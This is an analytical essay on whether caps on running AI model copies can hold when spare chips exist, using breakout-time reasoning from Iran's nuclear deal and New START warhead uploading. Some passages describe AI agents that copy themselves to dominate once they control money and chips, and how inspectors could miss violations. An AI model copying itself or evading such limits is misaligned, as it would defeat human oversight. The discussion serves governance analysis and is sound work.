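# Breakout Time for AI Copying: Can a Limit on Running Copies Hold When Spare Chips Exist?

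## What breakout time means, and what it means to copy an AI

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need, once it decided to violate the agreement, to reach the outcome the agreement is meant to prevent. Arms-control negotiators use it to judge whether a limit restrains a country or only describes what the country is currently doing. The same test applies to limits on AI. Suppose an agreement allows a firm or state to run 10,000 copies of an AI model, and that firm or state owns enough chips to run 100,000. An inspector on an ordinary day would find 10,000 copies running and no violation. But a trained model is a file and is easy to copy, so running the other 90,000 would take only an instruction to start them.

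### When a limit holds

A limit of this kind works if others can notice a violation and answer it before it succeeds. Written out:

detection time + response time < breakout time

The Washington Institute used much the same sum in a policy analysis of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The second term was "action time", the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. Both terms are hard to estimate, according to the analysis, because administrative delays and efforts to settle disagreements could easily take several months.

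The response window is the breakout time minus the response time. It is how long inspectors have to discover a violation while there is still time to stop it. If a violation takes 74 days to succeed and the response takes 60, inspectors have two weeks to find it. If the violation takes one day, the window is negative. Even cameras in every server room that reported violations instantly would not help, because the response would still take 60 days. The limit could work only if the response were faster or the breakout slower.

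Breakout time also depends on which outcome the limit is meant to prevent. Suppose the fear is a research project, such as designing a weapon, that takes a million copy-days of work, and assume, generously, that the work divides perfectly among copies. Then 100,000 copies finish in ten days, and breakout time is those ten days plus the time it takes to start the extra copies. The permitted 10,000 copies can finish the same project in 100 days without breaking the limit, so the limit only delays it. If the fear is instead a sudden mass of copies, as in a cyberattack, breakout time ends when the last copy starts running.

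Small violations of a limit need not matter if large ones are caught in time. When the Carter administration defended SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, it conceded that some cheating might go undetected. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the administration claimed that the United States would detect any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, and would do so in time to respond, perhaps by expanding its own arms programmes or leaving the treaty. The Heritage Foundation thought an agreement that the Soviet Union could admittedly evade, even in part, was a liability. The administration's standard seems more sensible for AI copies. It doesn't matter if a firm allowed 10,000 copies runs 10,050 undetected, as long as someone catches it before it reaches 100,000.

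Discovery in time also has to lead to something the violator dislikes. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He distinguished the reaction of world opinion from the injured country's political reaction, and both from the military measures that country might take to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or to go beyond it. With AI copies, a rival with spare chips could restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement by starting extra copies of its own, about as fast as the violator did.

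### What it takes to copy a model

A modern AI model is a neural network. Training it produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months, but running one copy of the finished model, which is called inference, needs only a small group of chips. To start a copy, an operator reads the weights from storage into the memory of those chips. A loaded copy is one set of weights held in memory and ready to run.

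The supply of chips with room for an AI's weights limits the number of working copies, because duplicates of the file on a disk do no work. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) include this condition in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* when they explain why digital minds could multiply so quickly. They call fast and exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available".

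A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, fills 1,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. An operator would probably use two standard servers of eight chips each. That would leave 280 gigabytes of memory free.

That spare memory matters because a loaded copy usually runs several sessions at once. A session is one stream of work, such as an agent working on a task or a conversation with a user. All the sessions on a copy share the same weights, but each needs its own memory for the intermediate results of the text it has processed so far. The 280 spare gigabytes can hold 140 sessions if each needs 2 gigabytes for a short text, but only 28 if each needs 10 gigabytes for long documents.

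A limit of "10,000 copies" could mean at least two things. If the agreement counts loaded copies, the firm could run between 280,000 and 1.4 million sessions. If it counts sessions, the firm reaches its limit with between 72 and 358 loaded copies. The two readings differ by a factor of 28 to 140, so if the agreement doesn't define "copy", the parties could disagree about what it allows even if no one cheats.

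A count of running copies also misses differences in speed. On the same chips, an operator can run a few sessions fast or many sessions slowly, and a session that runs twice as fast does twice the work in the same time. The literature on brain emulations considers a much wider range of speeds. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would, and nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. On that estimate, one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much to run as a thousand ems at human speed, but a cap on the number of copies would count it as one.

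At very low speeds, cost stops falling in proportion to speed, because a slowed mind still occupies memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulation's speed saves money until memory becomes the main cost, and saves very little after that. It reports that Hanson's middle estimate for this point is about one ten-billionth of human speed. Someone could therefore keep an enormous number of nearly dormant copies on modest computing power and then speed up a few of them.

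Present-day language models have a much narrower range of speeds than this, so the numbers don't apply to them, but the counting problem does. Hanson encountered a version of it when he considered how ems might vote. He concluded that one vote per em works badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but requires intrusive monitoring. A copy cap based on work rather than the number of copies would have the same difficulty, since an inspector would have to see how many sessions each loaded copy serves and how fast each one runs.

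### Why anyone would cap copies

The most direct reason is rivalry between states. A state that worries about another state's AIs doing research or hacking will care how many there are, and that number can change very fast because they are software.

Shulman and Bostrom describe problems that copying could cause within a single society if digital minds came to have moral status. If these minds received a basic income on equal terms, the growing number of claimants could quickly exhaust the state's capacity to pay. Equal votes would give political control to whichever minds copied themselves most. Shulman and Bostrom expect that the law would change if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Prospective parents might have to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or the state might issue reproductive permits by quota. A person who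 could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with the duplicates. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. The permit quota is the closest thing in their paper to a cap on copies, and it is part of a thought experiment about future institutions.

In the simplest form of the argument from selection, the AI agents that copy themselves most come to dominate, whatever their other qualities, and a limit on copying restrains that process. This argument does not depend on whether AIs have moral status.

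*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) examines how a population of uploads, an earlier name for emulations, would grow. A copied upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories make new hardware, if someone pays for it. The limits on reproduction then become economic and political. For example, an upload who is a contract lawyer might regard a copy's life as worth living above some minimum income. She, or anyone willing to lend her the money, would keep making copies while the going wage exceeded that minimum. Wages for contract lawyers would fall until they were near the lowest that any such upload would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. Even if most uploads refused to do this, a few willing ones would be enough to produce the same result. Because each copy inherits the values of its original, the population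 would shift over many generations towards values that favour growth.

Hanson thought the same pressure acts on humans, but too slowly to keep up with economic change. Copying removes the delay. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect that population dynamics which would take humans several centuries will play out in a fraction of one human lifetime. In an earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that uncontrolled competition might keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits competition favours.

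Today's language models do not ordinarily decide how many copies of themselves run. Their developers and customers decide, and they start more copies of whatever they find useful or profitable. This is still selection, but for what buyers want. It becomes the process Hanson described only to the extent that AI agents come to control money and chips themselves.

A cap on the total number of copies stops growth, but it does not stop one model from replacing another. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest version on the same hardware, and they expect economic pressure to make this frequent. Under a cap of 10,000, one aggressive variant could go from ten copies to all 10,000 while the total stayed the same. The cap might even increase competition for the limited places. To slow selection, it would need a rule about who gets those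 places, such as a ceiling for each model or owner. Inspectors would then need to know which model is running as well as how many copies there are.

Hanson does not want the cap. In 1994 he concluded that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them, since total wealth should rise even as wages fell. In the essay *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he objects to people who want strong limits on all reproduction in order to prevent strong selection pressures. They seem to him committed to cultural drift, whatever the consequences. Cultural drift is change in a culture's values with too little selection to weed out the harmful changes. His dispute with Bostrom is largely about whether the values that would win under strong selection are worth having. They disagree less about whether a cap is feasible. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson grants that strong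 global coordination could regulate copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### Copy caps and hardware caps

A limit on copying can take two forms. A copy cap limits how many loaded copies or sessions an actor may run. A hardware cap limits how many chips an actor may hold, power or use, regardless of what runs on them.

In the opening case, a copy cap of 10,000 leaves the firm with enough spare chips to run 90,000 more copies. Spare chips are any chips an actor holds that are not running permitted copies, whether they are idle, switched off, in storage or doing other work. A hardware cap at the same level would leave the firm with chips for only 10,000 copies. To reach 100,000, it would have to acquire nine times as many chips as it already has, then house and power them. The delay a hardware cap adds depends on whether it limits holding chips or only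 using them. A violator would have to acquire more chips under a limit on holding, but under a limit on use it could already have them and would only need to switch them to running copies.

Hardware would also be easier to inspect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that compute, the specialised chips that run AI, is easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. States can use satellites and intelligence work to learn something about each other's investments in chips and power supply without cooperation, but they cannot reliably learn in detail what those chips are computing. A copy cap is a rule about what chips compute, and Harack and colleagues rate rules about data-centre computation as not verifiable if states adopted them today. They expect that five years of serious effort would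 change this. One scheme they describe would put narrow-purpose verification hardware into data centres and add a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where sensitive computations could run without exposing secrets. Their forecast after the same five years is only "maybe" for agreements to detect and respond to computational emergencies, which are closer to what a sudden breakout would require.

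Hardware caps loosen with time, though, so they have a breakout time too. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic premises, that better algorithms may drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do. A fixed stock of chips could then support more copies or more capable ones. The stock can also grow, and faster chip factories shorten the breakout time. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware construction to be rapid wherever its output pays for it, and Hanson's em economy doubles every few weeks, an estimate he bases partly on how quickly today's factories could reproduce their own mass.

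## Iran's centrifuges and the one-year breakout target

Negotiators have used breakout time most openly in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran built plants full of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed, and says it wanted only reactor fuel. The same machines can make material for a bomb. Breakout time here usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), that time was on the order of weeks when the talks began. The American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

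The talks produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. It was mainly a hardware cap, limiting the machines as well as what Iran could make with them. But it let Iran keep thousands of surplus centrifuges in storage, which are the closest nuclear parallel to idle chips.

### How to calculate nuclear breakout time

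The calculation requires a target amount of material, the work needed to make it, and how fast the machines do that work.

The target comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At the 90 percent purity typical of weapons, this amounts to about 28 kilograms of metal.

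The threshold is partly a convention. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms and the US Department of Energy uses 4. Moore says that if the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often when it is already short of money.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), with a standard formula:

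SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The waste typically retains 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. At 0.35 percent, a bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium needs about 6,900 kilograms of natural uranium as feed, and the formula gives about 5,000 SWU, the same round figure the Washington Institute uses.

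Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 1 SWU a year. The JCPOA allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, so together they could do about 5,060 SWU a year:

5,000 SWU ÷ 5,060 SWU per year ≈ 1 year

Breakout time depends on the efficiency of the centrifuges as much as their number. The Washington Institute reports that the United States estimated an IR-1's output at 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) a year, while Iran used 0.66. At Iran's figure, breakout with the same 5,060 machines would take 18 months.

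A stockpile of enriched uranium shortens breakout time because part of the work is already done. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". The institute estimates that a country needs roughly 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to make one significant quantity. If Iran started with 1,000 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent, the formula gives about 1,200 SWU for the remaining enrichment, which the 5,060 machines could do in about three months.

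Most of the enrichment effort comes at the start, when the centrifuges must handle a lot of uranium-238 for each gram of uranium-235. Reaching 20 percent uranium-235 takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). This is why a few hundred kilograms of 20 percent uranium worried negotiators more than several tons of reactor fuel.

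Analysts also add time for breakdowns and for rearranging the pipes that connect the centrifuges, so their estimates are often longer than the result of this simple division.

### What the deal limited

The deal's terms are in the text that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed. The figures for Iran's programme before the deal come from *Uranium*, a chapter in a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the deal.

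| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,500 | 6,104 | 10 years at the Natanz plant, 15 at Fordow |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 9,900 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | nearly 20 percent until an interim agreement in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | nearly 12 tons in various forms | 300 kg of uranium gas, or the equivalent | 15 years |

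Defense One explains that negotiators could hold breakout time steady by allowing more stock and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, and enriching that much to 3.67 percent takes about 860 SWU. Starting with that work already done would shorten the one-year breakout time by about two months. On these figures, Iran would have had to give up about 860 machines for each further 300 kilograms of gas to keep breakout time the same.

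Before the deal, the usual estimate of breakout time was two to three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) puts the time under the deal at a minimum of one year, for at least ten years. A simple calculation that includes the permitted uranium stock gives about ten months. According to *Uranium*, the official figure was somewhat longer because it used the observed performance of the IR-1 centrifuge and assumed that Iran would keep its existing arrangement of machines, which suited reactor fuel better than bomb material.

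The chapter also mentions that Iran and the IAEA had to agree on how to measure a centrifuge's performance, so that a significantly improved IR-1 would break the limit even if the number of machines stayed the same. Without such a rule, Iran could have doubled its capacity without adding centrifuges.

The one-year breakout time was much longer than the deal's procedure for answering a violation. A complaint could go through the parties' joint commission, then ministers or an advisory board, and back to the commission, in 35 days. The old UN sanctions would then return after another 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Without an extension, sanctions could return 65 days after a complaint. That left about 300 days of the year for inspectors to discover the violation and for the sanctions, or something stronger, to change Iran's mind.

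### The centrifuges in storage

By January 2016 Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It moved them to a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA watched them continuously, and did not have to destroy them. Iran could take one from storage only to replace a failed machine of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

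Under the deal, Iran disabled some centrifuges more thoroughly than others. At Fordow, a smaller underground plant, some stayed in place but stopped spinning. Iran had to put the surplus machines in storage, along with their connecting pipework, valves and the electrical equipment that controlled their speed. It went further with one row of test machines, removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Each additional step added to the time and labour needed for a restart.

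Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, wanted Iran to destroy the old machines. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* called this the worst option, because centrifuges wear out and without spares Iran would have demanded factories to make new ones. The final terms followed this logic and barred Iran from resuming IR-1 production until the spares fell to 500. The stored machines made a quick restart possible, but they also kept the production lines closed. I think this was a reasonable trade, because a working centrifuge factory would probably have been the larger danger over ten years.

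The faster Iran could reinstall the stored machines, the shorter its breakout time would be. According to a separate policy brief from the Belfer Center, the machines were intact, with their piping, cooling systems and electronics, and Iran could plausibly reinstall all of them within 45 days, as the Iranian nuclear chief Ali Akbar Salehi had warned. If Iran did so and had 15,000 IR-1s running at Natanz on day 45, the original 5,060 would have done about 620 SWU by then, and the full set would finish the remaining 4,380 in another 106 days. Breakout from natural uranium would then take about five months instead of twelve. If Iran could reinstall only 1,000 machines a month, it would take about seven months.

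Reinstalling stored centrifuges seems to have counted for little in the official one-year estimate. *Uranium* lists it among the ways that non-government experts thought Iran could shorten breakout time by a few months or more, along with improving the IR-1 and exceeding the stockpile limit. JINSA (2022), an American think tank that opposed a return to the deal, included it as an explicit step. Its 26-week estimate for a revived agreement allows only three weeks to take advanced centrifuges out of storage and reinstall them, followed by 15 weeks to make low-enriched uranium, two to rearrange the machines, and about six to enrich from there to weapons grade.

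Inspectors would probably have seen a reinstallation begin. If they noticed machines leaving the storage hall on the first day, they would have all 45 days as warning. They would have much less warning if no one was monitoring the hall.

### From a year to less than a week

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2020 breakout estimates had fallen to between three and six months. Iran was then enriching with just over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines. That IR-1 count matches the 5,060 at Natanz plus the 1,044 the deal had left at Fordow, which suggests that Iran had restarted the machines still in place and left most of the stored IR-1s alone. Iran's uranium stock had changed more than its centrifuge count. It held 1,088 kilograms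 of low-enriched uranium, more than enough to make a significant quantity with further enrichment.

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal had required. Around the time of its presidential election that year, *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances* (Albright and Burkhard) put breakout at about one month. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week. That September, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) put it at zero. The last two estimates differ partly because of definitions. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent enrichment or more, so a country with enough uranium at 60 percent already holds a significant quantity without reaching weapons grade.

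The Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated in May 2025 that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to break out. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A second bombing campaign began on 28 February 2026.

No one outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with much confidence, because no one can check the inputs. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 covers 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), inspectors cannot verify where either stock is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that they have visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the other facilities, and that the IAEA cannot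 rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material. Inspectors also do not know how many centrifuges still work. American and Iranian officials have said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

Even a full return to the deal's limits would not have restored the one-year breakout time. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that the time would have been shorter because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Iran's engineers would have kept that knowledge even if the machines had gone back into storage.

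### Material, weapons and secret sites

Critics object that the estimate covers only the time needed to make the material. After enriching the gas, Iran would have to turn it into metal, shape the metal into a core, build an explosive system around it, and fit the result to a missile. When the JCPOA talks ended, US intelligence thought these other steps would take a year and that Iran could do them while it enriched the uranium. A State Department official still estimated about a year in 2022, but General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said "several months" in 2023.

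The time needed to build a whole weapon therefore changed much less than the breakout time. Under the deal, enrichment and weapon-building would each have taken about a year, so a weapon would have taken about a year. By 2022 enrichment would have taken a week, but a weapon would still have taken about a year. After the strikes, Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026) reported in May that American assessments still put the time to build a weapon at up to a year.

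The breakout figure left out the work of building a weapon, but it measured the part of the process that outsiders can see. The Arms Control Association accepts that confusing material with a weapon exaggerates how close the danger is, but it also says that Iran could hide the later steps more easily. Enrichment at a declared plant takes place in front of inspectors. Once the time needed for enrichment fell from a year to a week, most of the year still needed for a bomb was work that Iran could do in an unmarked building. I find this a convincing defence of the limit, though it doesn't justify reading the figure as a countdown to a bomb.

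Estimates of how long the later steps take depend heavily on how much a country has prepared. The IAEA estimates that turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal parts takes only one to three weeks, but it assumes that the factories exist, workers have tested the process, and the rest of the bomb is ready. US intelligence estimated a year for Iran because it thought the country still had gaps in its knowledge.

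The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls it highly improbable that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested weapon. Building more than one would take more material and time, giving others longer to intervene.

Secret sites are a more serious problem. The official one-year breakout estimate was based on Iran using its declared plants, but US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use hidden ones. Limiting Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges does little to lengthen breakout time if Iran has another 5,000 at a secret site.

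Defenders of the deal had two answers. Defense One argued that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer, since Iran could not use its known machines and material. The deal also made it harder to supply a secret plant with uranium and centrifuges, because inspectors could follow uranium from the ore onwards for 25 years and Iran could make centrifuges only within agreed limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production of bomb material in Iran.

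The second answer was only as reliable as the monitoring, which Iran cut back in 2021. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and still cannot confirm its exact location.

### What carries over to AI copying

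The same division gives a breakout time for AI copying when the danger is a fixed amount of work, such as a million copy-days of weapons design. Spare chips shorten that time, as spare centrifuges do, and inspectors need a reliable inventory to estimate it. A chip limit would also need a rule about measuring performance, because a cap on the number of chips would loosen whenever an owner replaced old chips with faster ones.

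Negotiators would first have to agree on a threshold. The IAEA could settle on 25 kilograms because physics puts rough bounds on how much material a bomb needs. There is no agreement on how many AI copies would be too many, and the number would depend on what the copies can do.

The larger difference is speed. Iran could not run a centrifuge much faster than normal, so even with every stored machine back in place, the gas would still have had to pass through the cascades for months. A trained AI model, like enriched uranium, is a kind of stored work, since its weights hold the result of the training computation. But inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, Iran could ship it abroad, and making one bomb would use it up. A model's owner can load the same file onto any number of chips and still have it afterwards.

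In the example with 15,000 centrifuges, breakout took 151 days, with 45 spent on reinstallation and 106 on further enrichment. If the danger from AI is simply a large number of running copies, there is no equivalent of the 106 days. The only delay is the time needed to put the chips back into service and load the weights. If the chips are already in their racks with power and cooling, like the idle centrifuges at Fordow, they don't need to be reinstalled either.

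AI copying also has no close equivalent to the year of weapon-building. A loaded copy can start work at once, whereas 28 kilograms of uranium metal still needs much more work before it can be used in a missile. A copied model might need new instructions or access to other systems before it could do serious harm, but its owner could prepare those in advance without starting any extra copies.

The JCPOA's treatment of surplus machines may therefore be more useful for AI than its one-year figure. An agreement could require owners to remove spare chips from their servers, store them away from the networking and power equipment, and let inspectors monitor the storage site. Such measures preserved a few weeks at the start of a process that would take Iran months, but a few weeks could be nearly all the breakout time for AI copies.

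## Stored nuclear warheads under a cap on deployed ones

A stored nuclear warhead is a finished weapon that a crew only has to fit to a missile or load on a bomber. That makes it a closer match for a trained model and a rack of spare chips than stored centrifuges are, since centrifuges still need months to enrich uranium for a bomb. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Both countries kept large reserves of stored warheads while it was in force.

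### What New START counted

Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, and could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. Missile silos, missile tubes on submarines and heavy bombers all counted as launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the negotiators included unused launchers in the 800 limit to stop either country from quickly expanding its deployed force.

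The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* gives total stockpiles of about 4,300 and 3,700 for the two countries, so each had more than 2,000 warheads beyond the 1,550 it could deploy. Some of these, especially Russia's, were short-range weapons the treaty did not cover.

New START therefore capped deployed warheads, which is something like capping running copies, and also capped launchers, the hardware. But a submarine missile that could carry eight warheads still counted as one launcher if it carried four, so a country could add warheads without adding launchers, much as a server with free memory can take on more sessions without more chips.

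New START's rule for bombers was looser still, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead whatever it could carry (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, estimated that about 50 working Russian bombers could carry nearly 600 weapons. The treaty would have counted them as about 50. A cap on AI copies that counted loaded copies but not the sessions each one runs would have the same gap.

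Each country's inspectors visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, and the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapon movements over the life of the treaty, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and stopped sharing data in early 2023. The State Department still judged that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, though it thought Russia may have gone over the warhead limit "by a small number" during 2024. The Carter administration had been willing to tolerate this kind of violation under SALT II.

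Reductions under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which preceded New START, were much easier to reverse. The treaty required each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012, but it did not limit launchers. A country could comply by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them, without destroying any warheads, missiles or silos. New START limited launchers, which also limited how many stored warheads a country could load.

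### How fast stored warheads could return

Returning stored warheads to missiles and bombers is called uploading. Two American groups estimated how many warheads the United States could upload. The Union of Concerned Scientists published its estimate in *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) a few weeks before the treaty expired, and the Federation of American Scientists published its own just after.

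| | Extra warheads, Federation of American Scientists | Extra warheads, Union of Concerned Scientists | Time | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | 480 | days or weeks | moving weapons out of storage |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 in theory | almost 1,000 | months | each submarine has to return to port in turn |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | 400 | years | labour, money and empty silos |

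On the second set of figures, the United States could exceed the old cap by about 30 percent within weeks and come close to doubling it within months. The last 400 warheads would take years. Breakout time under New START was therefore weeks, months or years, depending on how many extra warheads someone considered dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling (2009) argued that any country's nuclear potential should be described this way, by a schedule of how many weapons its government could produce by when. As an example, he asked whether Switzerland has an army and answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

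The speeds differ mostly because of where the spares are. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 but stores hundreds of their weapons at the bomber bases. The submarines go on patrol at different times of the year, so loading all of them takes many months even if loading one is quick.

Adding warheads to land-based missiles is slower because it takes more work. All 400 missiles carry one warhead each, but about half use a re-entry vehicle (the shell that protects a warhead on its way down) that would allow three. Filling those would bring the total to about 800 warheads. Korda's 2023 estimate was 950, which matches that total plus 50 more missiles, with three warheads each, in silos that are now empty. The Federation of American Scientists expects that refilling those silos would take several years.

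A military may not want to use all the room it has for warheads. With eight warheads on every missile, a submarine crew could no longer launch a small attack, which is why the realistic figure for submarines is about half the theoretical one. The United States could also reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each submarine to comply with the treaty. Korda calculated that this would add 56 missiles and 448 warheads, but thought it unlikely because the Navy will soon replace the submarines. Congress has since provided $62 million to reopen the tubes.

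Russia could also add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and load hundreds more weapons on bombers. If both countries used all their capacity, each could nearly double its deployed arsenal, though the Federation of American Scientists considers this highly unlikely.

### Since the treaty expired

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, without inspections. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not respond before the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told senators that an extra year would give the United States time to prepare for China's build-up without Russia "embarking on a rapid upload campaign", according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

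New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Russia had announced the day before that it no longer considered itself bound on warhead numbers, though the Kremlin promised a responsible approach. Hours after the expiry, Trump rejected an extension, called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. It is unclear whether the two governments reached an informal agreement. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the White House spokesperson answered "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries would keep to the old terms.

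Five days after the expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This may refer to the closed tubes, but the report is weak evidence because it describes the missiles as ICBMs, which are land-based, and because the money from Congress was for work after 1 March.

The American and Russian governments have blamed each other for the end of the treaty. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva said it ended because the United States was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He seems to have meant uploading. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement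 contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

So New START's central limit had a breakout time of weeks, yet as far as American officials could tell, Russia never seriously tried to break out. This is some evidence that agreements can hold despite short breakout times.

### Schelling on who gains by starting first

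Schelling had offered an explanation in 1962, in the essay "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". Diplomats were then discussing the abolition of all major weapons, and an obvious objection was that a disarmed country could rearm. Schelling assumed that it could. *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes him as writing that nothing "short of universal brain surgery" can erase the memory of weapons and how to build them. Disarmed countries would therefore still have to deter each other, using their ability to rearm. On this view, disarmament can be stable even if rearming is fast, as long as neither side gains a decisive advantage by starting first.

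Suppose two countries each need a year to build a bomb, and the first to succeed can force the other to surrender. A one-month head start wins, so in a crisis each has a strong reason to begin first. Now suppose each needs only a week, but the slower country still ends up with weapons it can use to retaliate. Beginning first then gains very little, so the second pair has a more stable agreement despite its much shorter breakout time.

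When he returned to the subject in 2009, Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would look like the first pair. A dozen countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice. The first to succeed might bomb its rivals' weapons facilities, or threaten to attack unless they stopped work. He saw one better possibility, a rushed "rearmament agreement" in which every side builds a small deterrent force under the inspections already in place, but he expected the urge to strike first to prevail.

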